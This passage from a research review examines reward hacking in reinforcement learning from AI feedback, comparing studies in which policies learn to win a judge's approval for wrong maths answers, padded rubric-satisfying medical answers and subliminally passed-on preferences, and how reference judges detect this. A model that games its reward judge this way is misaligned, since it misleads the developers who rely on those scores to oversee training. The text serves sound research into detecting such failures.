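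Passing on a favourite animal is different from self-preference, since a judge could pass on a liking for warblers without overrating its own family's answers, or overrate them without passing on anything. But the experiment is relevant to the idea that judges favour predictable text, because it rewards only predictability. In the four settings that the experimenters examined most closely, the part of the score that both twins' judges agreed on correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 with the policy's own log-probabilities when the judges were copies, and still at 0.90 to 0.95 when they came from the other family.

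An outside judge therefore rewarded nearly the same lists for being predictable. The policy's output also lost almost as much variety. For Llama's made-up words, entropy, a measure of variety, fell from about 3.0 to 0.07 with fine-tuned copies as judges and to 0.08 with fine-tuned outsiders. Some of the agreement between judges comes from length, since any judge gives a shorter list a higher total log-probability. Nobody has repeated the measurement on ordinary prose, where families differ more in style. If the result held there, changing the judge's family would do little to stop a policy from drifting towards predictable text.

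The same method can spread less harmless preferences. The experimenters told copies to value being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, the policy's description of its own manner had shifted reliably in six of twelve settings, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The experimenters did not repeat these runs with judges from another family.

### Learning to win approval for wrong answers

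Zhou studied a failure that is easier to measure, in which a judge approves wrong answers to school mathematics problems. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected, and measured accuracy with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw. After training, the judge passed many more answers, but accuracy did not improve. In otherwise identical runs that used the answer key as the reward, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so the judge's reward caused the gap to widen in the main experiment.

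Zhou also gave the answers from before and after training to judges that were not used in training. The table shows one run on the full test set of 1,319 questions. The shares of correct answers that the judges accepted are calculated from Zhou's published rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Correct answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
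| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 20 to 25 points for the other Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama, as one would expect if families share blind spots. But Gemma had less room to rise. Its increase from 76% to 92% closed about two-thirds of the gap to 100%, a similar share to Qwen3-8B's. Only Llama was clearly less susceptible to the new errors, but it also began to reject more correct answers, so it became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

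In a separate set of runs, Llama supplied the reward for a Qwen policy. Zhou measures the damage as the judge's pass rate minus the policy's true accuracy. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

On a fixed set of 128 questions, the gap after training was 0.40 with Llama as the judge (standard deviation 0.09 over three runs) and 0.61 with Qwen judging itself. But Llama was already stricter before training. Accuracy on these questions was then about 0.31, so if Llama's acceptance rates in the table hold for them, its gap began at about 0.26, while Qwen's began at 0.44. Training widened the gap by roughly 0.14 with Llama and 0.17 with Qwen, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the benefit of changing families therefore seems to come from choosing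 a stricter judge, and little from keeping the policy from exploiting the judge.

Using a panel of judges as the reward did no better. Zhou rewarded answers only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted them. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Qwen3-14B is related to both the policy and one of the panel's judges, so this result does not show how an unrelated judge would have responded.

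### Whether the judge's ability matters more than its family

Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with Gemma-3-12B as the policy. The results before training, together with those from the Qwen runs, allow a rough comparison of two judges on wrong answers written by two models.

| Judge | Qwen's wrong answers accepted | Gemma's wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 54% |

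Gemma was the more lenient judge whoever had written the answers. Qwen accepted 11 points fewer of its own wrong answers than Gemma did, while Gemma accepted about 19 points more of its own than Qwen did. On average, the same-family advantage was about 4 points, much less than the increase of 15 to 28 points that both judges showed after training. The two columns come from different samples, so the 4-point figure is only approximate. Llama went against the usual pattern, accepting 13% of its own wrong answers and 48% of Qwen's, though its own mistakes may have been easier to spot.

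Before any training, Zhou compared judges of different ability more directly, using programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to 120 recent problems, and hidden tests showed which solutions worked. In each of three runs, about 70 of the usable programs were wrong.

| Judge | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (the author) | 44.5% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0% | 87% |
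| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 95% |
| All three must accept | 16.4% | Not reported |

Replacing the author with Gemma to avoid family bias would have given a worse judge. The larger Qwen model was better on both counts, despite being from the author's family. The judge's ability at the task mattered more than its family here, and size was a poor guide to that ability, since Gemma had the most parameters of the three. The unanimous rule let through the fewest wrong programs, but it also rejects every correct program that any one judge rejects.

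Qwen3-8B also did best when Zhou used a simple substitute for training, in which each judge picked from 16 programs per problem. The gap between how often a judge approved its pick and how often the pick worked was 0.59 for the author model, 0.52 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen3-8B, so Gemma did slightly better than the author model on this test. The wording of the instructions made a larger difference than the choice among these three judges. Llama's gap went from −0.11 under a strict prompt to +0.72 under a lenient one.

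Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than changing its family. After training, Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution and reject anything uncertain. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. A judge that actually solves the problem itself accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets the problem wrong. Zhou then used a version of this judge as the reward, hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs.

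The conditions favoured this method, however. The policy had to answer without working through the problem and was right about 20% of the time, whereas the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens and the solving judge 2,048, so part of the benefit may come from having more room to reason. A judge that is weak at solving the problems gains nothing from the method, and on the programming problems, writing its own solution first made Qwen3-1.7B a slightly worse judge. The method also needs answers that a program can match, which rules out most of the open-ended tasks that developers use LLM judges for. The judge's family could matter here too, because a judge that shares the policy's mistakes will accept them even after solving the problem itself.

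### Stronger and weaker judges from outside the family

On open-ended tasks, developers often train with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. Their four main runs differed only in the subject and the training judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges come from OpenAI, so the judge in every run was from a different family than the model being trained.

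Mahmoud and colleagues checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
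| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave undeserved credit even though it came from a different family than the Qwen policy. By the end of the medical run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member thought the answers met. Undeserved credit from this judge also rose for larger Qwen policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, confirmed the difference between the weaker and stronger judges. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score with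 GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

The panel may miss some errors, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both training judges, and if it shares one of their mistakes, the panel will not unanimously reject the mistaken credit. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much the results vary between runs.

Before training, they compared several candidate judges, including the same-family Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the Qwen policy's answers. In 37% of all its decisions on the medical set, the Qwen judge credited a criterion that the panel rejected, against 10% for GPT-4o-mini and 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. This could be same-family preference, or the Qwen judge could be lenient towards everyone. They didn't use the same judges to score another family's answers, which would have separated the two explanations, and no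 training run used the Qwen judge.

### Outside judges as a check

Cost is one reason to use a strong judge only as a check. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token. The policy and both judges therefore came from three different families. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the policy's answers to questions from outside the training data.

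At first, both judges' scores rose. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In the science run, Claude's score dropped by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot explain this divergence, because it would only shift that judge's whole curve up or down. Claude could still have increasingly penalized a style that the policy was adopting. But the late answers merited lower scores, because they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every one ran to the length limit.

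Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. With half of the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average score from Claude over the last 200 steps was about 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. The training judge did not change, so this gain did not come from switching to a different family.

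Stopping training earlier could have helped more than leaving out half the criteria. Without this remedy, the science policy's best score from Claude was 67.5%, and its average over the last 200 steps was 50.4%. Leaving out half the criteria raised that average only to 57.4%. The best score overstates the benefit of early stopping a little, since it is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements. Even so, using the reference judge's scores to decide when to stop appears to help more here than changing the reward. Developers who do this need a different judge or human graders for the final evaluation, because they have selected the policy for scoring well with the reference judge.

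Checking with a judge from another family does not always reveal the problem. The table compares the studies, and its first row uses implied overall pass rates.

| Study | Policy | Training judge | Reference judge | Reference judge's verdict after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | Itself | Gemma-3-12B | Pass rate rose from about 81% to 93%, with no gain in accuracy |
| Zhou | Gemma-3-12B | Itself | Qwen3-4B | Accepted 62% and 64% of wrong answers in two runs, up from 35% |
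| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Panel of three frontier models | Score levelled off while the training judge's kept rising |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Score peaked and then fell |

In Zhou's experiments, a developer who relied on the outside judge would have seen an improvement that did not exist. In the other two studies, the reference judges were much stronger than the training judge, and their verdicts revealed the failure. The tasks also differed, so the judges' strength is only the most likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues could test this explanation with their existing data by checking whether GPT-5.4's verdicts alone show the same plateau as Claude's and Gemini's. If they do, a strong judge from the training judge's own family would have been enough to detect the problem.

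Reference judges can also miss a failure because they use the same rubric as the training judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it compared them without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness and 2.9 points lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. A useful check therefore needs different judging criteria as well as a different judge.

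Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that uses no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers per question, and compared the probabilities the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As training teaches the policy to write that way without seeing the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The check avoids having to choose a judge's family, but it depends on the rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

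### The missing test of masking and paraphrasing

Since no published RLAIF run appears to have tested masking or paraphrasing, the existing experiments offer only indirect evidence about what either would do.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the rules kept the animals' names out of every list, as masking would keep out a model's name. The preference still reached the policy, even when the lists contained only numbers. For made-up words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and for numbers they tended to favour larger or smaller values. A filter for obvious cues would miss these patterns. The experimenters also tried subtracting the original policy's log-probability from the reward, which removes much of the bonus for text the policy was already likely to produce. In the one setting they tested, S was 0.043 with the subtraction and 0.089 without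 it, and it was still positive in all eight pairs of runs.

Paraphrasing would disrupt patterns in letters or wording, but many of the errors in the other experiments were in the content. Zhou found that the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were clearly laid out, shorter than before and contained arithmetic errors, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them the answer met only part of a criterion, and in 35% the judge assumed something the answer never stated. A paraphraser could make the second problem worse by spelling out what the answer had left implicit.

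A direct test would train one policy several times with the same judge, showing the judge the original answers in some runs, answers without authorship cues in others, and paraphrases by a model from a third family in the rest. Human graders would then compare the policies' unedited answers. To measure the effect of family as well, experimenters could train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy, each with a Qwen judge and a Llama judge of similar accuracy. Let $D_{pj}$ be the rise in judge j's score for policy p beyond the rise in human ratings on the same scale. The same-family effect is

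$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(D_{QQ} - D_{QL}) + (D_{LL} - D_{LQ})\right]$$

where Q is Qwen and L is Llama. A judge that is easier to exploit whichever policy it trains adds the same amount to one bracket as it takes from the other, so its weakness cancels out. Zhou's experiments include a Qwen policy with each judge and a Llama policy judged by itself, but not a Llama policy with a Qwen judge. If the effect were clearly above zero with the original answers and shrank when the judge saw paraphrases, that would be the first evidence that rewording reduces family bias during training.
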